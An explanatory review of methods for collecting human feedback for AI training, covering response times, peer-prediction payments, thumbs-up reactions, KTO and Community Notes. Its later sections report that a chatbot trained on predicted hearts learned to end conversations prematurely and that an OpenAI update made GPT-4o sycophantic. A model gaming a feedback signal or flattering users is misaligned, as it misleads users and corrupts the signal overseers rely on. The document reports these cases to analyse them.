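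*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses human data less directly. It considers a system that must find a person's favourite option within a fixed total time. Questions that involve strong preferences are useful in that setting because people answer them quickly, and if the system records response times, the answers still carry information about the strength of the preference. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets and then used it to simulate that participant's answers. The method that uses response times made fewer mistakes in all three datasets. It did about as well when the response times included the short delay before a decision begins. But because the model generated the answers, these tests can't show whether it describes people correctly.

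Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (*Preference Learning with Response Time*, 2025) developed a training loss that is less sensitive to errors in predicting how long a choice should take. They tested it on a large collection of AI-generated images, using an existing scoring model in place of people's tastes and the drift-diffusion model to simulate choices and response times. The results therefore provide no evidence about how human raters behave.

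The successes with human response times involve short questions about food or money. People can take in two snacks at a glance, and none of the questions requires them to read several paragraphs or check a fact.

### Other reasons for a slow answer

Two chatbot replies of 300 words each take nearly two and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A 10% difference in reading speed changes that time by about 14 seconds, which may be longer than the decision itself takes.

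Even a constant delay changes an answer's weight if nobody subtracts it. With a boundary of 1, adding half a unit of reading time to a decision that took a quarter of a unit lowers its weight from 3 to about 0.4. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate a delay that is the same for every answer by comparing the fast-answer averages at three values of λ instead of two. Reading time varies between answers, and they leave delays of that kind for future work.

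For longer texts they suggest adding length to the features that determine v. This is unlikely to work well, because anything added to v pushes the rater towards one of the replies, whereas a long text slows her down whichever reply she prefers. Subtracting an estimated reading time is also a problem, because a rater may stop reading as soon as she sees that one reply is nonsense, and her short reading time is then a sign of a strong preference.

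Careless fast clicks do more harm than distraction. If a rater leaves to answer the phone, her choice gets a weight near zero. When this happens equally often to everyone, it shrinks the estimated average without changing which reply comes out ahead. Careless clicks are worse because the method gives the fastest answers the most weight. With a boundary of 1, a random click after 0.05 time units gets a weight of 19. Such clicks also make the boundary look closer than it is, since the estimate of b depends on the fastest answers. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* warns that attention varies among crowdworkers and suggests tracking their eye movements to filter out unreliable answers, but this would remove the main advantage of response times, which is that they take no extra equipment or effort to collect.

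Differences in caution are harder to deal with. Echenique and colleagues prove that their first estimate of b approaches the lowest boundary in the group when raters have different boundaries. Suppose some raters have a boundary of 1 and others 2, and all favour a reply by v = 1. If the researcher uses a boundary of 1 for everyone, the estimated preference averages the correct value of 1 for the less cautious raters, but about 0.14 for the more cautious ones. If more cautious raters tend to favour accurate replies and less cautious raters tend to favour friendly ones, the group's estimated preferences will lean towards friendly replies.

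It would help to estimate a separate boundary for each known group, such as each type of task or pool of raters. A researcher with many answers from each rater could estimate a boundary for each person, but would then lose one of the method's advantages, which is that it needs only one anonymous answer from each rater.

Raters might also change their behaviour if they learned that quick answers count for more, for example by clicking faster when they wanted a reply to win.

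Echenique and colleagues write that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet log response times. MultiPref is at least a partial exception, though it records the time spent on the whole form. A more useful log would record when both replies appeared and when the rater chose one, before any further questions. Developers could then check whether response time predicts strength of preference by asking some raters to repeat a comparison or to say how much better the chosen reply was.

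### Speed and confidence about facts

The drift-diffusion model can also describe someone deciding whether a claim is true. Here v measures how strongly the evidence in her mind favours "true" over "false". Her faster answers aren't always more reliable because, as Echenique and colleagues point out, choice and time are independent for a given v and b. For example, if every claim has a v of 0.5 in the correct direction and b is 1, she is right 73% of the time whether she answers quickly or slowly.

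Speed becomes informative when some claims are easier than others. Suppose half the claims have a v of 2 and the other half a v of 0.5, again in the correct direction. Quick answers then come mostly from the easy half.

| Time taken | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 75% |

A researcher could in principle use this relation to attach a probability to a plain "true" or "false" answer. Because v and b are unknown for real raters, she would have to measure how accuracy falls with response time, using claims with known answers.

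The evidence that this would work is mostly indirect. Psychologists have long used the drift-diffusion model for memory and perception, where answers can be right or wrong, and it accounts for both choices and response times. Research on AI feedback has concentrated on preferences. Sawarni and colleagues write that a large difference in value leads to a "fast and confident choice", but their raters were simulated and had no confidence to report. Echenique and colleagues, *ResponseRank* and the food study did not compare response times with stated probabilities for factual claims either.

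Speed also reflects a rater's beliefs, which may be wrong. Someone who has heard a popular myth all her life may immediately call it true. For her, v is large and points in the wrong direction, so treating her speed as a sign of accuracy would make a false claim look more likely to be true.

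## Paying raters for agreement when the truth is unknown

The bets in the urn experiments needed an outcome to settle them. No such outcome shows whether a chatbot's reply was helpful, so a researcher who wants to reward careful ratings can only compare them with other people's ratings.

The simplest scheme pays two raters whenever they give the same answer. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game in which two strangers saw the same picture and scored by typing the same label. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment schemes, illustrates the weakness of paying for agreement with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognizes the species does better by typing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species.

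### Turning a yes into a forecast

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays a rater for how well her answer predicts that of another rater, her peer. She gives only a simple report, such as yes or no. The researcher converts it into a probability that the peer will say yes, then uses a proper scoring rule to set the payment for that probability.

Suppose the researcher knows that when one rater finds a reply helpful, there is an 80% chance that another will too, and that when one doesn't, the chance is 30%. A yes then counts as a forecast of 80% that the peer will say yes, and a no as a forecast of 30%. The table shows the payments in dollars if each rater earns 1 minus the Brier score. The last two columns assume that the peer answers honestly.

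| Rater's answer | Peer says yes | Peer says no | Average if she believes yes | Average if she believes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| No | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

Honesty pays best whichever opinion she holds. Lying costs 25 cents on average, which is the squared gap between the two forecasts.

Peer prediction can also reward honesty from a rater who expects to be outvoted. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, consider a restaurant that satisfies between 40% and 80% of its customers, with every value in that range equally likely. A satisfied customer should expect the next one to be satisfied with probability 62%, and a dissatisfied customer should still put the probability at 57%. If the researcher paid for plain agreement, both would claim to be satisfied.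 Under peer prediction, both do best by telling the truth, but the two forecasts are so close that a lie costs only about a third of a cent when the top payment is a dollar.

The researcher must know the two forecasts in advance, and the raters must share them. A rater with a different expectation should pick the answer whose forecast is closer to her own. In the first example, she should say yes whenever she thinks a peer is more than 55% likely to say yes. Her choice is a bet with a known cutoff, like the bets against a known chance, but it is on another person's answer instead of the truth. A lawyer who is sure that a reply contains a legal error, but expects most raters to miss it, earns more by approving the reply.

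### When everyone says yes

If all the raters say yes to every reply without reading it, each earns 96 cents. Honest raters earn only 82 cents on average, because the 60% who believe the answer is yes earn 84 cents and the rest earn 79. A rater who alone switched from yes to no would earn 51 cents, so nobody has a reason to switch alone.

A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if no one gains by being the only one to depart from it. Kong and colleagues show that honesty, "always yes" and "always no" are all equilibria of basic peer prediction. They propose choosing the scoring rule carefully and fining a rater whenever all the others give the same answer. The fine doesn't distort her choice, because her own answer can't affect it, but it makes it less profitable for everyone to give the same answer regardless of what they think. With enough raters, honesty becomes the best-paid equilibrium.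 In one fairly unfavourable example, at most 30 are needed.

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested whether people would discover a lie that paid better than the truth. Nearly 2,000 online workers played a Halloween-themed game in groups of three or four, for 20 or 30 rounds. Each player secretly received a sweet from a house that gave out either mostly M&M's or mostly gummy bears, then told a clown which sweet they had received. The clown's payment depended on what the other players claimed. Players also saw a summary of the others' earlier claims.

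| Payment rule | Honest play earns | Best-paid uniform claim earns | Games that ended on a uniform claim | Games that ended on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "M&M's" pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 | about 46% (M&M's) | 5% or fewer |
| Both uniform claims pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% (gummy bears) | under 4% |
| Uniform claims pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

Under the first rule, only 8% of games began with everyone claiming M&M's. Under the second, players settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Making uniform claims unprofitable kept players from coordinating on them but didn't make the players honest. A fourth rule, under which uniform claims were not an equilibrium, produced no honest games either.

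Workers in a comparison group received a flat 90 cents per round. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with 15–20% under three of the four peer-prediction rules. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm when answering honestly takes no more effort than answering strategically.

That condition limits how far the experiment applies to rating work. The players only had to report a sweet they had already seen, whereas judging a long reply takes effort, and flat pay gives a rater no financial reason to make that effort. The players also had many rounds with the same people in which to learn a joint strategy. Those on flat pay played alone, so they had nobody to coordinate with.

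An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, which Lehmann describes, did measure effort. People had to identify which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one, and could do extra, unpaid tasks to see marbles drawn from it. One group bet on the true box, another bet on other people's answers, and a third received flat pay. Those who bet on the truth did the most extra tasks, and those on flat pay did the fewest. Seeing more marbles made people more accurate. The researchers explained the payments in full and never told participants that honesty was best, so this is fairly direct evidence that rewards based on peers can make people work harder.

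### Scoring across several tasks

A researcher can remove the reward for empty agreement by paying raters only for agreeing more than they would by chance. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed such a rule for yes-or-no answers in 2013. Two raters judge reply B. The first also judges reply A, and the second also judges reply C. Each rater gains a dollar if their answers on B match, and loses a dollar if the first rater's answer on A matches the second's on C. The raters don't know which replies will be used for which comparison.

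In the example with forecasts of 80% and 30%, honest raters agree about the same reply 76% of the time. Their answers about two different replies match 52% of the time because yes is common. They earn 76 − 52 = 24 cents on average. If both always say yes, their answers match in both comparisons and they earn nothing. A single rater who always says yes, or who flips a coin, also earns nothing on average.

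Paying raters for exact matches can reward misreporting when there are more than two possible answers. Two people who grade essays from 1 to 5 will often give adjacent grades, so they could earn more by agreeing to report every 2 as a 1. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses had given one another. The condition that makes exact matching safe held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more.

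Their alternative, correlated agreement, counts two answers as a match if they occur together on the same task more often than chance predicts. A 2 and a 3 may then match, so merging grades no longer raises the payment. They prove that no joint strategy pays more than honesty, and that any strategy that ignores the task pays strictly less. Some other strategies can pay the same as honesty, such as reporting a neighbouring grade that matches the same answers.

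The proof assumes that the tasks look alike beforehand, that raters care only about their average payment, and that the researcher knows which answers tend to occur together. With many tasks, she can estimate these correlations from the answers.

Correlated agreement still pays raters whether they agree about quality or about something easier to see. Suppose half the replies are long and two raters approve exactly those. Their answers always match on the same reply and match half the time on different replies, so they earn 50 cents, about twice what they would earn by answering honestly. Shnayder and colleagues mention checking a random fraction of answers against trusted ones as one remedy.

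Most tests of correlated agreement have used existing answers. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated it and other mechanisms on three million grades that students of the course provider edX had given without such payments. A related scheme, the peer truth serum, pays more for matching on a rare answer than on a common one. According to Lehmann, researchers tried it with students grading each other's work and with paid online workers, and found small but significant improvements in data quality.

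### Bonuses and cutoffs

A rule that maximizes a rater's average score when she is honest may fail if she cares about something else, such as whether her score clears a threshold. Many platforms pay a bonus only above a certain score, or stop hiring people who fall below one.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that correlated agreement can then reward lying. Suppose two raters judge the same two replies, and the rule uses each reply once to reward agreement and once to penalize it. A rater gets the worst possible score only if she gives the two replies different answers and her peer gives the opposite answer to each. With the probabilities from the earlier example, this happens to an honest rater about 3% of the time. It never happens to a rater who always says yes, so a rater who only wants to avoid the worst score does better by always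 saying yes than by being honest.

They propose a stricter standard, stochastically dominant truthfulness. If a rater's peers are honest, honesty must give her at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. Honesty is then the best strategy for any rater who prefers higher scores.

One way to meet the standard is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, as the binarized scoring rule does. But a single win or loss is weak evidence about a rater's work. Zhang and colleagues calculate that for plain agreement over 100 questions, this conversion makes the score one-tenth as sensitive to effort, relative to its random variation.

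Their other solution, enforced agreement, fixes how many of each rater's answers count as yes. If the target is 60 out of 100 and a rater says yes 75 times, the computer changes 15 randomly chosen yes answers to no. It then pays her for plain agreement with a peer. Someone who says yes to everything has 40 random answers changed and, in the running example, agrees with an honest peer 52% of the time. An honest rater who says yes exactly 60 times agrees 76% of the time.

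Zhang and colleagues prove that enforced agreement meets their standard for yes-or-no opinions, as long as one rater's yes makes another's more likely. The proof fails with three or more possible opinions. They took the correlations between raters from two existing sets of labels, one for chemical compounds and one for tweets, and simulated the rest. Nobody has yet shown that people answer more honestly under this rule.

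### Raters who know more than they report

All these proofs for yes-or-no answers also treat the rater's private opinion as a yes or a no. But a rater who is 60% sure and one who is 95% sure have different expectations about their peers, and this can change which answer pays best.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) gives an example that fits essay grading. Each grader's impression is the essay's quality plus a personal error, both drawn from bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The teacher asks graders to pass essays that seem better than 0.1 and pays them simply for agreeing with a peer. A grader whose impression is 0.11 should pass the essay, but she knows her impression is probably a little too favourable. She puts the chance that a peer will pass it at only 48%, so she fails it.

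Once graders near the line do this, the effective cutoff rises to perhaps 0.13, and graders just above the new cutoff have the same reason to fail their essays. The cutoff keeps rising until everyone fails everything. If the teacher had started with a cutoff below zero, it would have fallen until everyone passed everything.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule stops this drift, but Frongillo and colleagues find that it often leaves only one possible cutoff, which depends on what raters know, not on what the researcher asked for. In the essay example, that cutoff is zero, which corresponds to the average essay. The cutoff determines what a researcher can infer about a rater's belief from a yes. A researcher who tells raters to say yes only when they are 70% sure can't rely on such a payment to make them follow that instruction.

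Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking raters to answer "low", "medium" or "high" under correlated agreement, then converting the answers to yes or no. They calculate that this gives the researcher more stable cutoffs to choose from.

### Agreement on rankings

Raters need no cutoff to compare two items, since they only have to say which is better. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) use this to pay raters who have detailed impressions but report only a ranking.

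Their rule breaks each ranking into pairs. A rater gains a point for each pair that she and a peer put in the same order and loses a point for each pair they put in opposite orders. If she ranks three replies A, B, C and her peer ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so she scores 1. The rule extends to partial rankings, such as a list of the best five.

Chen and colleagues prove that this rule meets the stricter standard of Zhang and colleagues, however detailed a rater's private impressions are. The proof needs three assumptions:

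- Before seeing the items, raters have no reason to expect one to be better than another.
- Errors affect all items in the same way, although some raters may be more accurate than others.
- For any two items, a rater's impressions are more likely to match their true order than to reverse it.

Under these assumptions, a rater's own order is always her best guess at a peer's order. Several standard models of ranking satisfy them, including a version of the one behind Bradley-Terry. But the assumptions require a single true order that everyone is trying to identify. A rater who likes short replies and knows that most people like long ones has a reason to hide her taste, and such disagreements are common in AI feedback.

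Raters could also agree in advance to submit the same ranking. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the replies separately for each rater, so that a rule like "put the first one on top" no longer produces agreement. If raters can't coordinate on labels, no strategy pays more than ranking honestly, and the only other one that pays as much is for every rater to reverse their honest ranking. Shuffling doesn't stop raters from agreeing to rank replies by length, though.

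The tests used simulated raters and an existing dataset of people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. In the simulations, honest rankings had the predicted advantage at every score. In the sushi data, real rankings mostly earned more than random ones, though not at every score, and the payment fell as the researchers scrambled a ranking further. The people who ranked the sushi were not paid this way, so the test shows that the score tracks the quality of a ranking but does not show that it makes people more honest. The method also needs at least two people to judge every pair, and many preference datasets have only one judge per pair.

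### Asking how others will answer

Basic peer prediction requires the researcher to know how one rater's opinion predicts another's. With the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, the researcher gets this information from the raters by asking each of them for their own answer and for the share of other people they expect to give each answer.

Part of a rater's score depends on how accurately she predicts the share of raters who give each answer. The other part rewards her if her own answer is more common than people predicted. This second part is ln(x/y), where x is the actual share of raters who gave her answer and y is the geometric average of the predicted shares. If 40% say yes and the average prediction was 25%, everyone who said yes gets ln(1.6), or about 0.47, for this part.

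To see why this rewards honesty, suppose a rater believes the answer is yes and therefore expects 80% of others to say yes. She expects those people to predict a yes share of 80%, as she does, and the 20% who say no to predict only 30%. The average prediction would then be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%, and the geometric average would be slightly lower. Because she expects yes to be more common than the crowd predicts, reporting it should earn her more.

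The original method needs many raters, and it too has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as honesty. It is also hard to explain, so most experiments have just told people honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that these experiments test the effect of the claim, not of the payment. The claim does seem to work. In one experiment, people said they would give away 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, 47% when they were told honesty paid, and 44% when the donation was real. In another, 81% voted for a hypothetical donation, 66% after hearing the claim, and 40% when the money was real.

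In one version, people saw their scores after each answer but were never told that honesty was in their interest. They claimed to recognize fewer made-up names as the survey went on, which is some evidence that the scoring itself encouraged honesty. Danz and colleagues also told their students that honesty was in their interest, but with the truth serum that is true only if the other raters are honest too.

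The same two questions can help find the right answer when most people are wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the crowd predicted.

Suppose a researcher asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but 65% of people say yes, and on average they expect 90% of others to agree. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that many people get this wrong, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is that 83% will say yes and 17% will say no. Since 35% actually say no, "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule picks it as the surprisingly popular answer.

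According to MIT, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence, and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. These are relative reductions, so if a majority vote got 30 questions out of 100 wrong, the rule would get about 24 wrong. Risk Frontiers puts the total at 490 questions, 290 of which included confidence ratings.

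This partly solves the problem of shared misconceptions, which adding more votes can't fix. It works only if an informed minority realizes that others are mistaken. If nobody knows the capital, the predictions can't reveal the error. The rule also picks an answer without estimating the probability that it's right.

### Paying for a probability

Even when paying for agreement works as intended, it only gets raters to report their simple judgments honestly. In the first example, every "yes" counts as a forecast of 80%, whether the rater was barely persuaded or certain. The researcher supplies that number, which is a forecast of what a peer will say. A researcher who wants a probability from each rater still has to ask for one.

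She could then pay raters according to how close their numbers are to other people's. Lehmann describes a 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 online participants made ten forecasts. Some earned more for matching the forecasts of a separate group with an excellent record. These participants were significantly more accurate than people on flat pay, and not significantly less accurate than people whose pay depended on what happened.

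The participants probably trusted the expert forecasters to be close to the truth, so predicting the experts' forecasts was much like predicting the outcome. Raters may not trust ordinary peers as much. If a rater believes a claim is 90% likely to be true but expects the others to settle on 60%, paying her for being close to their answer gives her a reason to report 60%.

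## Thumbs, helpfulness ratings and other reactions

Paid raters judge every item they are given, but a chatbot's users choose which answers to react to, and they ignore nearly all of them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The developers clicked one of the buttons on about 0.6% of turns. Users aren't paid for these reactions, so they have little reason to lie, but the few answers that get reactions may differ from the rest.

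### What a thumbs-up is worth

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 600 good and 400 bad. Users give good answers a thumbs-up 4% of the time and a thumbs-down 0.5% of the time. They give bad answers a thumbs-up 2% of the time and a thumbs-down 3% of the time.

| Reaction | Good answers | Bad answers | Chance that the answer is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 24 | 8 | 75% |
| Thumbs-down | 3 | 12 | 20% |
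| None | 573 | 380 | 60.1% |

Of the 47 reactions, 32 (68%) are positive, although only 60% of the answers are good. A thumbs-up doubles the odds that an answer is good, because good answers get one twice as often as bad answers do. A thumbs-down divides the odds by six. 95% of the answers get no reaction, which leaves their odds almost unchanged.

Users in this example react to good and bad answers about equally often (4.5% and 5% of the time), so the 68% is too high mainly because they like some of the bad answers. In practice, differences in who reacts can matter much more. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) mentions a deployed system whose reactions were 34% positive when its true quality was estimated at about 83%. If that estimate is right and every reaction was correct, dissatisfied users must have reacted about nine times as often as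 satisfied ones.

### Finding the reaction rates

The same 32 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down could come from a better chatbot with less forgiving users. Suppose 800 answers are good and get a thumbs-up 3.5% of the time and a thumbs-down 0.5% of the time, while the other 200 are bad and get a thumbs-up 2% of the time and a thumbs-down 5.5% of the time. The totals don't change, but an answer with a thumbs-up is now 87.5% likely to be good. More reactions of the same kind wouldn't show which chatbot the researcher has. She needs to know the error rates, as with votes on factual claims, and also how often people don't react.

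Those rates have to come from answers judged independently of the reactions. A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain only about 32 with a thumbs-up, so it is more efficient to judge perhaps 200 answers from each row of the table and weight the results by how common each row is. The rates will also measure the wrong thing unless the judges share the users' idea of a good answer.

A researcher who has judges hardly needs thumbs to measure overall quality. Judging 400 random answers gives the share of good ones with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Thumbs are more useful for finding individual bad answers, or for noticing changes between judged samples if users' habits stay the same.

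Morandi and Viswanathan try to avoid judging individual answers by sorting conversations into topics and weighting each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of reactions. For example, code might make up half of all conversations but draw 90% of the reactions. If 40% of the reactions to code and 90% of the other reactions are positive, the raw share of positive reactions is 45% and the reweighted share is 65%. This corrects for topics that attract more feedback, but not for unhappy users reacting more often than happy ones within a topic.

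That requires an assumption about how often each group reacts. They tested several versions on UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI replies, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating the reactions. The raw share of positive reactions differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. With rough prior knowledge of the reaction rates, the estimates were off by 4 to 13 points. Without it, every version was off by 22 to 33 points, hardly better than the raw share.

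Morandi and Viswanathan write that an operator can get the necessary facts from the feedback itself, using how often a thumbs-up arrives and how many more thumbs-down there are than thumbs-up. But these counts depend on both the quality of the answers and how readily people react. The two chatbots above have identical counts, although one gives 60% good answers and the other gives 80%. The prior knowledge therefore has to come from another source, even if it is only an informed guess.

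### Turning reactions into rewards

Developers can also skip the estimate and train a chatbot directly on replies marked good or bad. Preference methods such as DPO need two replies to the same prompt, but a user normally sees one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization in *KTO* to train on single rated replies. They named it after two psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

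For each reply, let r be the logarithm of how much more likely the model is to give it now than before training. The reference point z is the average of r over the replies the model currently gives, which the method estimates roughly. With

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(r − z))),

a reply marked good earns p and a reply marked bad earns 1 − p. The parameter β sets how quickly the curve flattens. At a typical β of 0.1, with z at zero, doubling the probability of a good reply raises what it earns from 0.50 to about 0.52. Training adjusts the model to earn more on average, and developers can give good and bad replies different weights.

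The implied response rule is again the logistic curve, with the reference point in place of the second reply. The further a reply's value lies above what a person has come to expect, the more likely she is to approve of it. For a simple yes-or-no classifier, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) derives the method as a variant of logistic regression.

Ordinary logistic regression uses a logarithmic score, which is proper, so it can learn that 70% of people like a certain kind of reply. Kahneman-Tversky optimization can't. If a share s of the reactions to that kind of reply are positive, the average reward with equal weights is

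sp + (1 − s)(1 − p).

This is the linear reward that pushed judge models to state 0 or 1, with a cutoff at one half.

This cutoff depends on the weights given to good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good examples 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With 32 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down, equal totals require each thumbs-down to count about twice as much as a thumbs-up, which puts the cutoff at 68%. This is the overall share of positive reactions, so the model learns to favour replies with an above-average share of thumbs-up.

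A proper score isn't necessarily better for this purpose. When Ethayarajh and colleagues switched one model to the logarithmic version, its result on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 53.5 to 42.5. One reason may be that the original method nearly ignores examples that strongly contradict what the model has learned, some of which are mislabelled.

Kahneman-Tversky optimization did about as well as DPO or better for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It still beat DPO on one model after the researchers randomly discarded 90% of the good examples. However, in their main experiments, they used preference pairs and labeled the preferred reply good and the other bad. Real users don't choose at random which replies to react to, and the experiments don't test how that selection affects the results.

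### When training pursues the reaction

Training on reactions can change the reaction rates. Suppose it makes the bad answers in the first example more flattering, and they get a thumbs-up 4% of the time instead of 2%. Thumbs-up rise from 32 to 40 without any answer getting better. Good and bad answers now get thumbs-up equally often, so a thumbs-up no longer carries information about quality. The bad answers' reactions are 57% positive, so Kahneman-Tversky training with equal weights would favour them.

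Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart, or "love reaction", that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. Users do so about 0.1% of the time. The researchers trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

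| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The most heavily trained version learned to say goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. People seldom love a refusal, even a correct one, so rewarding predicted hearts worked against safety. The 28% gain in hearts amounts to only about 280 more per million messages, and the model's overall helpfulness score was lower.

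OpenAI had a much more public failure with GPT-4o. It released an update to ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28 because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's detailed account.

The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The update also included fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

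The thumbs signal therefore probably contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much. OpenAI published no comparison with the same update without that signal. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI's offline evaluations before release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so the company was partly testing the model on the same kind of signal it had used in training. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the user trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

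In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Han and colleagues had a rough measure of long-term satisfaction at Meta, which was whether users were still active in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds of still being active then. But cheerful users may leave more hearts and come back more often, and people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. OpenAI's more direct remedy was to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good.

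### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), is designed to correct for who reacts. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Raters choose which notes to rate, and early research found that they tended to pick notes by people on the other political side. A simple count of ratings would therefore partly measure how many people from each side chose to rate the note.

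Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the algorithm while the system still had that name. It codes a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating as

overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the pattern of ratings, by minimizing the squared prediction errors. It has no information about anyone's politics, but two groups of raters who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up with viewpoints of opposite sign.

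Take two notes and an overall average of 0.4. All the raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1.

| Note | Average rating from +1 raters | Average rating from −1 raters | Share of ratings from +1 raters | Raw average | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 90% | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.4 |

Note A has the better raw average because most of its ratings come from the side that likes it. The algorithm gives it a viewpoint of 0.4 and a quality of only 0.2. Note B appeals equally to both sides, so its viewpoint is 0 and its quality is 0.4. The real algorithm also penalizes large numbers, and it penalizes quality five times as heavily as viewpoint, so a note gets little credit for quality from ratings that viewpoint can explain.

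Under the 2022 rules, a note with a quality of at least 0.40 counted as helpful and appeared under the post. A note at −0.08 or below counted as unhelpful, and notes in between needed more ratings. The algorithm ran twice, and after the first run it dropped raters who had written too many poor notes or whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time. This removed about half of all raters and ratings.

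Surveys by Twitter's own researchers supported the method. People who saw a note it had chosen were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a simple supermajority. The company used that same survey to pick the algorithm, and picking a winner this way tends to exaggerate its advantage. A later survey, with a lower threshold for choosing notes, found that people who saw one were 26% less likely to agree with the post.

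These surveys measured whether notes changed readers' minds, not whether the notes were right. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that nobody has a true value of note quality to compare with. They also describe a weakness in the algorithm, which treats a new rater as neutral until she has rated enough notes. A partisan with a new account therefore looks impartial.

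Recent evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites several studies in which crowds came close to experts, while *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) cites work in which the system lagged behind expert fact-checkers in many cases. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on simulated notes, where they knew which notes were helpful, and found that it suppressed a substantial share of the helpful ones.

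*Fact-check?* (2026) compares notes with the verdicts of Grok, the chatbot on X, on 19,042 posts that users had asked it about. Volunteers wrote notes flagging 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false and 10.0% of those it judged true, and notes on the false posts were also more likely to pass the algorithm. Multiplying the rates for the two stages gives a displayed note on about 7% of the false posts and 1.6% of the true ones. A displayed note is therefore fairly strong evidence that Grok would call the post false. The absence of one lowers the odds by only about 6%, so here too it is nearly uninformative. Grok also makes mistakes, and over a third of the displayed notes on "true" posts added context without disputing the main claim.

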